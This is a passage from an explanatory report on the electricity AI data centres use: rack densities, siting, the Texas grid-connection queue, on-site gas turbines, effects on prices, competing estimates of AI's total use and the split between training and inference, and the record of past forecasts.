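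Smaller models need much less. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example just fits on one H100, and a standard server with eight of those chips draws at most about 10 kW. That would overload a 4–5 kW rack but suits a 10–14 kW one, the most common kind at 14% of the sites in the 2026 survey. An operator can run a useful AI service in such a rack with ordinary air cooling and AC power.

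Of these changes, energy storage to smooth sub-second power swings is the one needed mainly for training. A hall used only for inference probably needs less of it, though many operators will want one design that can handle both as demand shifts.

In the Uptime Institute (2026) survey, 21% of operators named generative AI inference as a reason for their densest racks, up from 14% a year earlier, and 21% named training. Far more named business software such as databases. Seventy percent of operators planned high-density construction or upgrades within a year, but much of that is for racks well below 50 kW. The IEA expects many data centres to keep their traditional design, and others to set aside part of the building for AI while the rest still hosts websites and company software.

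## Where AI data centres are built and how they get power

A thousand of the 130 kW racks described in the previous section draw about as much power as 100,000 American homes, and companies now install several thousand on one site. Getting that much electricity often takes longer than constructing the buildings.

### From 35 megawatts to a gigawatt

Conventional sites are much smaller than AI data centres. Many are colocation sites, whose owners rent space, power and cooling to other companies. *Data Centers 2026* (datacenterrichness, 2026) quotes a data-centre landlord who leased 35 megawatts to one company in 2016 and predicted deals ten times that size from 2022.

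Web hosts also prefer to be near their users, because a browser may exchange several messages with a server before it shows a page. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, so each exchange over that distance takes an extra 10 milliseconds. This delay hardly matters to someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's reply, and it doesn't matter at all when a company trains a model. In principle, an AI campus can therefore go wherever there is land, power and a fibre line.

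Most large AI data centres in the United States are fairly close to cities. The IEA studied 21 American AI sites with planned capacities of 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts, and 19 of them lie within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city of at least 100,000 people. That is a generous definition of "close", since a site near the 65-kilometre limit may have only farmland around it. Once finished, many of these sites will draw far more power than the city nearby.

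The IEA estimated the capacity of 21 data centre sites from their completed floor space, which doesn't show how many servers are running. Both floor space and estimated capacity tripled within 18 months, with capacity reaching more than 6 GW in total. The average is about 0.3 GW per site, half the planned capacity of the smallest site.

Data centres of all kinds tend to cluster. The IEA defines a cluster as a group of sites within a 100-kilometre radius with a combined capacity of at least 500 megawatts. About 60% of the world's capacity is in clusters now, and the share would pass 70% if companies built everything they have announced. Part of that increase follows from the definition, because each of the 21 AI sites would count as a cluster by itself when complete. In northern Virginia, the most important data-centre area in the world, nearly all planned capacity is in or next to the existing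 cluster. Texas is getting new clusters, some near cities such as Dallas and others close to energy supplies.

### Capacity and actual use

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the capacity available to computing hardware alone. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which led in September, has 946 megawatts. The order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

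Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws, if it knows how many chips the site has. Otherwise, it works backwards from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. For Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch AI reported estimates of at least 830 megawatts based on a company filing, about 850 based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the gas turbines. These three methods are fairly independent, so their close agreement is good evidence for that site, but many other sites have less evidence available.

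Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, should reach 2.263 GW in 2028. This is less than half the 5 GW at the top of the IEA's range, partly because Epoch AI leaves out power for cooling and lists a planned site only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely.

These are all nameplate figures, the most a site can draw. Average use is lower, because operators install servers gradually, keep spare equipment for reliability and leave room for growth. An Electric Power Research Institute study cited by the IEA found that large company-run sites used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average over a year, and smaller colocation sites used 57%.

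With Epoch AI's usual allowance of 20% for cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 megawatts. Over a year, it would use 10.9 TWh at full power but only 8.2 TWh at 75%. An established AI campus may run above 75% because idle accelerators are so expensive, but a newly opened one probably runs well below its limit.

### Money and memory chips

According to the IEA, an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including its computers, which is five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates a cost of $35.8 billion for the 946-megawatt site of that name, or about $38,000 per kilowatt.

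Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025. For 2026, the IEA counts $715 billion in announced spending by the largest cloud companies and several newer ones, an increase of 75%. If all of it went into AI data centres at $45,000 per kilowatt, it would pay for about 16 GW. The spending will absorb nearly all the cash these companies generate from their operations, so they are borrowing more. The pace of construction now depends partly on what lenders think of AI's prospects.

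Memory chips are another limit. A leading GPU system had less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027, partly because accelerators running inference have to store the model's weights and every user's key-value cache. Each gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Analysts it cites think there is enough memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide.

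### Why power became the limit

| What a developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection, in many places | up to 5–10 years |

Connecting a data centre to the grid takes a long time because the grid operator first has to work out whether its lines and power stations can supply the site when demand is highest, and a utility may then have to build new lines. A large project also affects whether the grid can supply other projects. In Texas, the operator used to study requests one at a time, and each new request could invalidate the studies of projects further along in the process.

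Some places lack the grid capacity to connect every proposed data centre. After the Canadian province of Alberta invited data centres, developers asked for 16 GW of power, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

### The queue in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, publishes unusually clear figures on requests from large electricity users. The record peak demand on its grid is 85.5 GW.

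| Date | Requests in the queue |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| April 2025 | 130 GW |
| January 2026 | over 230 GW |
| June 2026 | over 438 GW |
| July 2026 | about 498 GW |

ERCOT (2026) attributed nearly 90% of the June total of capacity requested, or about 390 GW, to data centres. Even if Texas received every AI server that the world's memory supply allows, filling these data centres would take almost 16 years. At $40,000 per kilowatt, they would cost nearly $16 trillion, while the IEA expects global data centre investment to total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Some of the requests are for cheaper, conventional sites, but most of this capacity clearly won't be built any time soon.

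Developers often apply for power in several places for a single project, and they ask for more than they expect to use because capacity is scarce. ERCOT says the forecasts based on these requests are wrong and blames developers who apply too early (Cobler 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that only a small fraction of the 438 GW is connected and running.

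ERCOT now studies eligible projects together in batches. In August, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, gave state legislators a breakdown of the July total (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). About 205 GW was eligible for the first batch, while 274 GW had no qualifying study. The most advanced group, whose earlier allocations ERCOT intends to preserve, totalled 65 GW, or three-quarters of the state's record peak demand.

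Under ERCOT's timetable, developers will learn in spring 2027 how much power they can have, and must then put up financial security and show that they control the land. These requirements should remove many speculative projects. But ERCOT set the timetable before 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections pending an audit. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

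### Gas turbines on site

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, nearly always from gas and nearly always in the United States. The IEA counts over 100 GW of planned gas capacity on data-centre sites, but only about 5.6 GW is under construction. It used satellite images to track 63 of these plants, which have a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, construction had not started on 75% of that capacity, down from almost 90% a year earlier. Finished plants made up about 5% of the capacity in both years.

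Turbine orders are another reason for this caution. American buyers ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, but the IEA could trace only a tenth of that directly to data centres.

A site also needs far more turbine capacity than its own demand, because turbines break down and need maintenance. They are available 85–95% of the time, whereas data centres typically aim to have power for at least 99.999% of the year, which allows about five minutes without it. A 1 GW site needs twenty 50-megawatt turbines running at once. If each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all twenty are available is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Extra turbines help quickly:

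| Turbines | Total capacity | Time short of 1 GW per year, 95% available | Time short of 1 GW per year, 85% available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 GW | 5,600 hours | 8,400 hours |
| 24 | 1.2 GW | 52 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 28 | 1.4 GW | 3 minutes | 155 hours |
| 34 | 1.7 GW | under a second | 24 minutes |

This simple calculation fits the IEA's estimate that 1 GW of demand needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. It slightly overstates the effect of maintenance, which an operator can schedule so that few turbines are off at once. It also understates the risk of losing fuel, since a fault in a shared gas pipeline could stop all the turbines together. Larger turbines cost less per kilowatt, but losing one removes more power, so a site that uses them needs more spare capacity.

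Turbines are also too slow to follow the power swings of AI training. The IEA describes a training block whose power draw rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A running 30-megawatt turbine that can change its output by 15 megawatts per minute would take over a minute and a half to make the same increase, so these sites need batteries as well.

The IEA estimates that on-site electricity from turbines available 85% of the time costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial users of the grid in Texas and Louisiana. Fuel accounts for only about $34 of the on-site cost, at the gas price and efficiency the IEA assumes.

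Developers may find it worthwhile to pay more for electricity if they can get it sooner. Running one kilowatt of equipment for a year takes 8.76 megawatt-hours, so paying $200 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 adds about $1,200 a year. The equipment costs at least $40,000 per kilowatt. If it lasts five years on average, it has to earn at least $8,000 per kilowatt each year to cover its purchase price, and it earns nothing until it has power.

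The main attraction of on-site gas is therefore speed, but turbines now have long waiting lists too, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster than a grid connection. It expects data centres worldwide to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030, a fraction of what developers have planned. Some of that capacity will be temporary. For example, one site in Tennessee started with more than 400 MW of turbines and scaled them back after it got a 150 MW grid connection.

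### Renewable and nuclear contracts

Most data centres still use the grid, and many of their operators sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular wind farm, solar farm or other plant. Technology companies accounted for about 40% of the renewable electricity that businesses contracted for through these agreements in 2025.

These contracts help finance new plants, but they don't determine which power stations supply a data centre at a given moment. A company can buy enough solar power to match its annual use and still run on gas or coal at night. Google and Microsoft aim to match their use in every hour by 2030, which usually requires batteries or a steady source such as nuclear or geothermal power.

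Nuclear contracts cover both existing and planned reactors. Microsoft has agreed to buy about 835 megawatts from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart in 2027. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from an operating plant, which doesn't by itself add to the supply. Agreements for small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers hope to build in series, grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. But IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes these agreements as conditional, and the first such reactors are expected to start only around 2030.

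### Local opposition

At least 37 American states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, but many residents don't want one nearby. The research group Data Center Watch, which the IEA cites, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

That count includes delays, so some of the projects may still go ahead. Opponents' concerns include the local environment and energy costs. The IEA thinks their resistance could also affect whether governments keep offering the tax incentives.

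### Do data centres raise electricity prices?

A new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has. For example, if a grid's power stations and lines cost $6 billion a year and its customers use 100 TWh, the fixed cost is $60 per megawatt-hour. Another 10 TWh of demand from new data centres lowers this to about $55 if the existing equipment can supply it, but raises it to about $65 if the grid needs new plants and lines that cost another $1.2 billion a year. In the second case, other customers pay part of the increase unless regulators charge it to the data centres.

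The best evidence that data centres raise prices comes from PJM, the grid operator whose area includes northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and the price depends on its demand forecast. In the two most recent auctions that the IEA examined, the price reached the regulatory limit. PJM's independent market monitor named expected data-centre demand as a key cause. Other causes included delays in connecting new power stations and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit for reliability. Because forecasts may include speculative or duplicate projects, customers could pay for capacity to serve data centres that are never built.

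However, in a comparison by the IEA, American states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally didn't have larger price increases. In the European Union, prices often rose while demand was flat or falling. But the comparison doesn't control for fuel prices, taxes or regulation, and state averages can hide increases near a cluster of data centres. It also ends in 2024, before companies had built most of the capacity at the largest AI sites.

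Prices for future delivery of electricity in Texas also support this. In March 2026, prices for delivery up to 2030 were roughly flat apart from seasonal changes. Traders apparently expected supply to keep up with demand, or doubted that the queue reflected real demand. These prices are weaker evidence for the later years, because fewer contracts are traded for those years, and they date from before the queue grew from 230 to nearly 500 GW.

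Oversized grid connections are a particular problem. A data centre's fairly steady demand should help spread fixed costs, but a utility that builds lines for 1,000 MW has to recover their full cost even if the site draws only 570 MW on average. Larger deposits and rules for reclaiming unused capacity would reduce this risk.

More flexible demand could reduce the need for new power plants and transmission lines. The IEA calculates that existing power systems would have room for all the data-centre capacity it expects by 2035 if the sites could cut their demand in 0.1% to 1% of hours, or about 9 to 88 hours a year. Batteries could cover some of those hours. Postponing computing work is harder, especially for owners of colocation sites, who often can't tell which of their tenants' jobs could wait and may face penalties if they interrupt the wrong one.

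## Estimates of the electricity AI uses in total

Researchers estimate AI's total electricity use in three ways: counting the servers that manufacturers have shipped and multiplying by the power each one draws, adding up the electricity that companies report, or multiplying the number of AI queries by the energy each one takes. Building plans and connection requests are a poor guide to current use. Counting servers gives roughly 95 to 150 TWh worldwide in 2025, between a fifth and a third of all data centre electricity use. Multiplying queries gives less than 4 TWh. Both estimates can be about right because answering text queries is a small part of what AI chips do.

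### Counting servers

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024 and slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity. This figure comes from a model. The agency starts with market researchers' data on server shipments, works out how many servers are still in use and estimates the average power of each kind:

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

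A server that draws 1,000 watts at most and 300 when idle averages 440 watts at 20% utilisation. More than two thirds of that is idle power. The agency then adds storage and network equipment and multiplies the result by a PUE for each type of data centre.

| Type of data centre, 2025 | Computing equipment | PUE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 177 TWh | 1.13 | 200 TWh |
| Colocation and service providers | 114 TWh | 1.49 | 170 TWh |
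| Companies' own | 61 TWh | 1.89 | 115 TWh |
| All | 352 TWh | 1.38 | 485 TWh |

The agency's figures for AI cover whole sites that have large numbers of accelerator servers. These sites' electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030. This implies that they used about 150 TWh or a little less in 2025 and about 100 TWh in 2024. On those numbers, AI-focused sites accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh that data centres added in 2025.

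The research firm Gartner (2026) breaks down the total by type of equipment instead of by site. It estimates that in 2025 AI-optimised servers used 95 TWh, conventional servers used 193 TWh, and cooling and other infrastructure used 159 TWh, a total of 447 TWh. It forecasts a total of 565 TWh for 2026, with AI-optimised servers using 175 TWh, or 31% of it.

That 31% excludes the cooling that AI servers need, because Gartner puts all cooling in a separate category. If the infrastructure's electricity is divided among the servers in proportion to their own use, AI's share for 2026 rises to 47%. This is probably too high, since AI servers tend to be in efficient buildings. With the PUE of about 1.15 that American researchers use for AI sites, the share would be about 35%.

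### The United States and China

The IEA's method follows one that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed over two decades. The laboratory estimated that data centres used 176 TWh in the United States in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. That figure still appears in official publications such as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). In a June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity. They model growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which gives about 234 and 302 TWh.

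They also lowered their estimates for earlier years, mainly because their data supplier now thinks manufacturers shipped fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than it had reported before. The growth they report for 2024 implies about 168 TWh in 2023, instead of their earlier estimate of 176.

The IEA's figures for the United States are close to these, at 183 TWh in 2024 and 224 TWh in 2025. The similarity is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the IEA takes its server lifetimes, power and utilisation from the laboratory's earlier work. The IEA also assigns more electricity to computing equipment and less to the buildings, and these differences partly cancel out in the totals. For 2024, it gives 139 TWh for the equipment and a PUE of 1.32, while the laboratory's total and its PUE of 1.45 imply about 132 TWh for the equipment.

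The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that data centers use 256 TWh of electricity in the United States and 74 TWh in China (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*). The IEA's estimate for China is 58% higher, at 117 TWh. Both organizations found that global use grew by 17% in 2025, but they differ on the total, which the authority puts at nearly 2% of the world's electricity.

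### How busy the servers are

Shipment data don't measure how heavily servers are used, so researchers have to assume it. In their 2024 report, the Berkeley researchers assumed that AI servers doing inference ran at 40% of their maximum computing intensity on average. Industry experts have since told them that this was much too high, because operators buy enough servers for the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues now assume the same level for inference as for companies' ordinary servers, which reaches only 20% by 2030, and 80% for training. They acknowledge that hardly any measurements exist to check these figures.

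Experts also disagree about how much power an idle AI server uses. Measurements at another national laboratory, Brookhaven, support a figure of 20% of rated power, and a hardware architect at a large chip company agreed. Other experts thought the figure could be as high as 50% in commercial services, because operators may keep chips in a more active state so they respond faster.

The table shows the effect on a hypothetical server rated at 10 kilowatts that draws 7 when busy:

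| Utilisation | Idle power 2 kW | Idle power 3 kW | Idle power 5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0 kW | 3.8 kW | 5.4 kW |
| 30% | 3.5 kW | 4.2 kW | 5.6 kW |
| 40% | 4.0 kW | 4.6 kW | 5.8 kW |

The highest average is nearly twice the lowest, although the server is the same in every case. Even in the lowest case, idle power accounts for more than half of the electricity (1.6 of the 3.0 kilowatts). In Google's measurement of its own chatbot, idle machines accounted for only 10% of the energy per prompt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Berkeley definition counts a server that answers a few requests at a time as mostly idle.

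Chip counts are uncertain too. Analysts often estimate how many chips a manufacturer sold by dividing its revenue by an assumed average price. Custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, are harder to count because the companies that design them rarely say how many they use. Custom chips made up 27% of the roughly seven million accelerators in the laboratory's data for 2024. The data is worldwide, but Smith and colleagues assume that all these chips went to the United States. Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Taiwan, so the assumption makes the American total at least slightly too high.

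### Adding up company reports

The IEA also calculated that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) together used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, 20% more than in 2023. That is about a quarter of the agency's estimate for all data centres that year.

Company reports have the advantage of being based on billed electricity. But the IEA's total still includes an estimate, because the agency had to derive Amazon's electricity use from figures for its water use. The reports also come out late. When the IEA published its study in April 2026, none of the four companies had reported for 2025.

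The larger problem is that these figures cover everything the companies run, from email and video to rented servers, and don't separate out AI. Adding the AI developers' own figures would count the same electricity twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies. The figures also omit AI sites that belong to companies outside the group, such as Oracle and xAI. The 110 TWh is therefore useful for checking models of data-centre electricity but can't provide a total for AI.

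### Multiplying queries by energy

The IEA's query calculation is short. Suppose people send 10 billion queries a day and each takes 1 Wh:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

If people sent AI services 10 billion prompts a day and each used 1 Wh, the total would be about 3.7 TWh a year. That is less than 1% of the electricity that data centres use and about 2.4% of the roughly 150 TWh that AI-focused sites use. Ten billion is roughly the number of internet searches worldwide each day, and four times the 2.5 billion daily prompts that ChatGPT received in mid-2025. The 1 Wh assumption is about three times the published figures for a short answer, to allow for some heavier requests. At 0.34 Wh each, short answers would use 150 TWh a year only if people requested 1.2 trillion a day, or about 150 per person.

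The calculation needs two numbers that nobody has. The IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI, and the average energy depends on what they ask for. Bahi worked out what a billion people would use if they all had the same daily habits:

| Daily use per person | Energy per person per day | Total for a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 short answers | 1.7 Wh | 0.6 TWh a year |
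| 20 short answers, 3 with reasoning | 21 Wh | 7.7 TWh a year |
| 30 short answers, 10 with reasoning, 5 long documents | 72 Wh | 26 TWh a year |
| 20 short answers, 20 images, 2 short videos | 279 Wh | 100 TWh a year |
| 20 short answers, 10 agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 550 TWh a year |

The last total is nearly as much as Gartner's forecast for all data centres in 2026. Bahi presents these profiles as illustrations, and there aren't enough data centres for a billion people to delegate ten such tasks a day. The figure of 150 Wh per agent task comes from one heavy user's logs. At 25 Wh, the low end of the range given earlier for a shared service, the total would be 94 TWh.

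Even with far lighter agent use, in which 100 million people each delegated one 150 Wh task a day, the tasks would use about 5.5 TWh a year, more than the IEA's 10 billion queries.

### OpenAI as a test case

OpenAI's own figures show that the gap between the methods exists even within one company. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 1.1 gigawatts over the year. Running at 50–75% of that capacity, OpenAI would have used 5 to 7 TWh in 2025.

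Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference. If the electricity was divided the same way, inference used about 2.5 to 3.7 TWh. But OpenAI's own figure for an average query is 0.34 Wh, and at that rate 2.5 billion prompts a day would use only 0.3 TWh a year. The first estimate, which is based on capacity, is 8 to 12 times as high. Even at 1 Wh per prompt, the total would be only 0.9 TWh.

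Part of the difference may come from servers that were installed but not yet running, or that were waiting for requests. The prompt count also leaves out companies that use OpenAI's models in their own software, and the 0.34 Wh figure may not include images, video or long programming sessions. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each of these contributes. Recommendation systems can't explain much of the gap, because OpenAI doesn't have a social network or a search engine on the scale of Meta's or Google's.

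### What else AI chips do

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10–15%. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics.

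Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. It says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which includes Gemini for business customers and the chips that outside companies rent. Meta owned about 10% and, by outside estimates, used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025 for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

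Meta's recommendation systems may therefore have used about 5% of the world's AI computing. If their share of the electricity was the same, they used 7 or 8 TWh, about twice as much as the IEA's 10 billion queries. The comparison is crude because some chips use more electricity than others for the same computing, but it shows that a system few users think of as AI can easily use more electricity than text answers.

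Training and idle capacity probably account for much more of the gap. Smith and colleagues assume that about 35% of the electricity used by American AI servers in 2024 went to training. If the same share applies to the 150 TWh for AI-focused sites, training takes about 50 TWh and leaves 100 TWh for inference. Under the laboratory's assumptions about utilisation and idle power, at least half of that 100 TWh is idle power. This leaves at most about 50 TWh for all the computing in chatbots, agents, video generation, recommendations and business software. These assumptions were made for one country and are based on little measurement, so the division could be quite inaccurate.

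### What counts as AI

The totals for 2025 depend heavily on where the researcher draws the line:

| What the total includes | Electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10 billion text queries a day at 1 Wh (hypothetical) | 3.7 TWh |
| AI-optimised servers, without cooling (Gartner) | 95 TWh |
| The same servers, with the overhead of an efficient AI site | 109 TWh |
| The same servers, with a proportional share of all infrastructure | 147 TWh |
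| Whole AI-focused sites (derived from the IEA's figures) | about 150 TWh |
| All data centres (Gartner and the IEA) | 447–485 TWh |

The last two AI totals are nearly the same, but they cover different things. The IEA counts everything at an AI site, including any storage, databases and ordinary web services, but leaves out accelerators in mixed data centres. Gartner counts AI servers wherever they are. Gartner puts growth in 2025 at 84% for its AI servers, and the IEA puts it at 50% for its AI sites, so their totals for 2024 must have been further apart.

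A rough estimate from chip counts suggests that AI servers used less than 150 TWh in 2025. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts powered the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would need about 18 gigawatts at that rate. They would use about 118 TWh in a full year at 75% of capacity, and the world had far fewer of them for most of 2025. However, older chips need more electricity for the same computing, so the true figure could be higher.

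Some AI also runs on servers without accelerators. Smith and colleagues include a group of AI servers that have only ordinary processors, with extra memory and faster network connections, and assign all of them to inference. A conventional web server that runs a small model to filter spam would still count as conventional. So would a server that runs searches or software tests for an AI agent, even though that work happens only because a model triggers it.

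Whether to count recommendation and advertising models is more a question of definition than of measurement. Companies used them long before ChatGPT, but today's versions run on the same accelerators as language models and often have a similar design. It makes sense to include them in a total for machine learning. An estimate of the electricity added by the chatbot boom should exclude what these systems would have used without it, but nobody can observe that amount.

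Estimates of AI's total electricity use usually leave out manufacturing. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, list seven stages at which AI affects the environment, from making the hardware to disposing of it. National statistics count a chip factory's electricity under industry, often in a different country from the data centre. None of the 132 per-task estimates in TokWatt includes manufacturing, and only one fully counts idle capacity. Multiplying such estimates by the number of queries therefore gives a total that is too low even for the queries alone.

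### Training against inference

The IEA writes that the balance of AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", but it gives no shares. Several other estimates do, including the Berkeley figure and the one for OpenAI. Epoch AI has used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend $23.3 billion on rented AI infrastructure for inference in 2026 and $19 billion for training.

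| What the figure describes | Training and research | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity of American AI servers, 2024 | 35% | 65% |
| OpenAI's computing, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic's spending on computing, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Spending on rented AI infrastructure, 2026 | 45% | 55% |

These figures can be reconciled, because leading developers do far more training than other companies. If leading developers use 45% of the world's AI computing and devote half of it to inference, while everyone else devotes 80% to inference, the overall share for inference is about 67%, close to the Berkeley figure. The 80% is invented, but many companies that use AI never train a large model, so their share should be high. Bahi and colleagues cite a finding that most organisations use more energy to run models than to train them, but this doesn't apply to a company like Anthropic, which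 does far more training than most.

Money and computing capacity are also imperfect measures of electricity use. Under the Berkeley assumptions, a training server works at 80% of its capacity and an inference server at about 20%. The hypothetical 10-kilowatt server would average 6 kilowatts in training and 3 in inference. An even split of servers could therefore mean that two thirds of the electricity goes to training. Research teams probably don't keep their servers that busy, which would lower training's share.

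Inference's share of a developer's computing also depends on which capacity is counted as the developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI didn't pay for that computing before 2026. Anthropic does pay when cloud companies run its models for their customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is debatable whether such capacity should count as the developer's. Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's share would add about 25% to OpenAI's total. All of that addition is inference, so inference would rise from 50% to 60% of the total.

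The share of AI's electricity attributed to inference depends on what counts as training. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, according to Epoch AI. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. At the same company, inference will use most of the electricity if training includes only the final runs, but the split may be even if training includes all the research.

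Published energy figures for individual training runs are too old to show how training compares with inference today. The best known is an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, a 2020 model. At 0.34 Wh per answer, ChatGPT would have used that much in about a day and a half in mid-2025. Developers haven't published the energy used to train several of the most advanced recent models.

Across the industry, inference probably uses more electricity than training, perhaps around two thirds of the total. The evidence doesn't support the same claim for every leading developer, at least for 2025. More people have started using agents since then, which has probably raised the share for inference.

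### Disclosure rules and missing numbers

The European Union has the most detailed reporting rules. A 2024 regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. The reports cover whole sites and don't separate AI from other work. The EU's AI Act also requires most developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this information to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

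For their US estimate, Smith and colleagues relied on commercial shipment data and conversations with industry experts. They call for collecting more data with data-centre companies and for more direct measurement of equipment. The IEA also wants companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. It notes that no company that has published a per-query figure has said how its planned capacity will be divided among training, video, agents and other work.

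These estimates would improve most if the largest cloud companies published their electricity use by type of work. Four of them used a combined 110 TWh in 2024, and even a rough division into training, recommendations, their own AI products and rented capacity would replace a series of assumptions. The next most useful data would be measurements of utilisation and idle power for inference servers. In the Berkeley model, raising both from 20% to 30% increases projected electricity use by about a fifth, more than any other single change the researchers tested.

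Estimates based on queries would improve most with data on how many tasks agents perform and how much energy they use to reread stored text. A more exact figure for a short chatbot answer would help much less. If the true value were twice OpenAI's 0.34 Wh, the estimate for all ChatGPT prompts at the mid-2025 rate would rise by only about 0.3 TWh a year.

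## Forecasts of data-centre electricity and their past record

Forecasters start from an estimate of current use, so an error there carries over into every later year. In 1999, two American writers estimated the internet's electricity use at about eight times its actual level and predicted that computers would use half of US electricity within a decade. A later study found that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 with nearly the same amount of electricity. Their electricity use has since started growing again, and forecasts for 2030 range from about 950 to more than 1,200 TWh, two to three times as much as in 2025.

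### Half the grid within a decade

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity. Including computers that weren't connected to it raised the share to about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's electricity within ten years. Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, contains the full article and the e-mails and letters that followed.

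The estimate relied on high figures for each machine. For example, Huber and Mills assumed that a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, and wrote that 12 hours of use a week came to about 1,000 kWh a year. Even at 1,000 watts, that much use comes to 624 kWh. A group of researchers and officials told Forbes that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts.

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, went through the report behind the article item by item:

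| Item | Mills | Corrected | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers at internet companies | 72 TWh | 5.5 TWh | 19 kW per machine, with cooling, instead of 250 |
| Web sites | 52 TWh | 2.1 TWh | Five sites per server, and 0.3 kW instead of 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 TWh | 4.8 TWh | A phone company's figure for energy per minute |
| PCs in offices and homes | 75 TWh | 12.2 TWh | 200 W instead of 1,000, and fewer hours |
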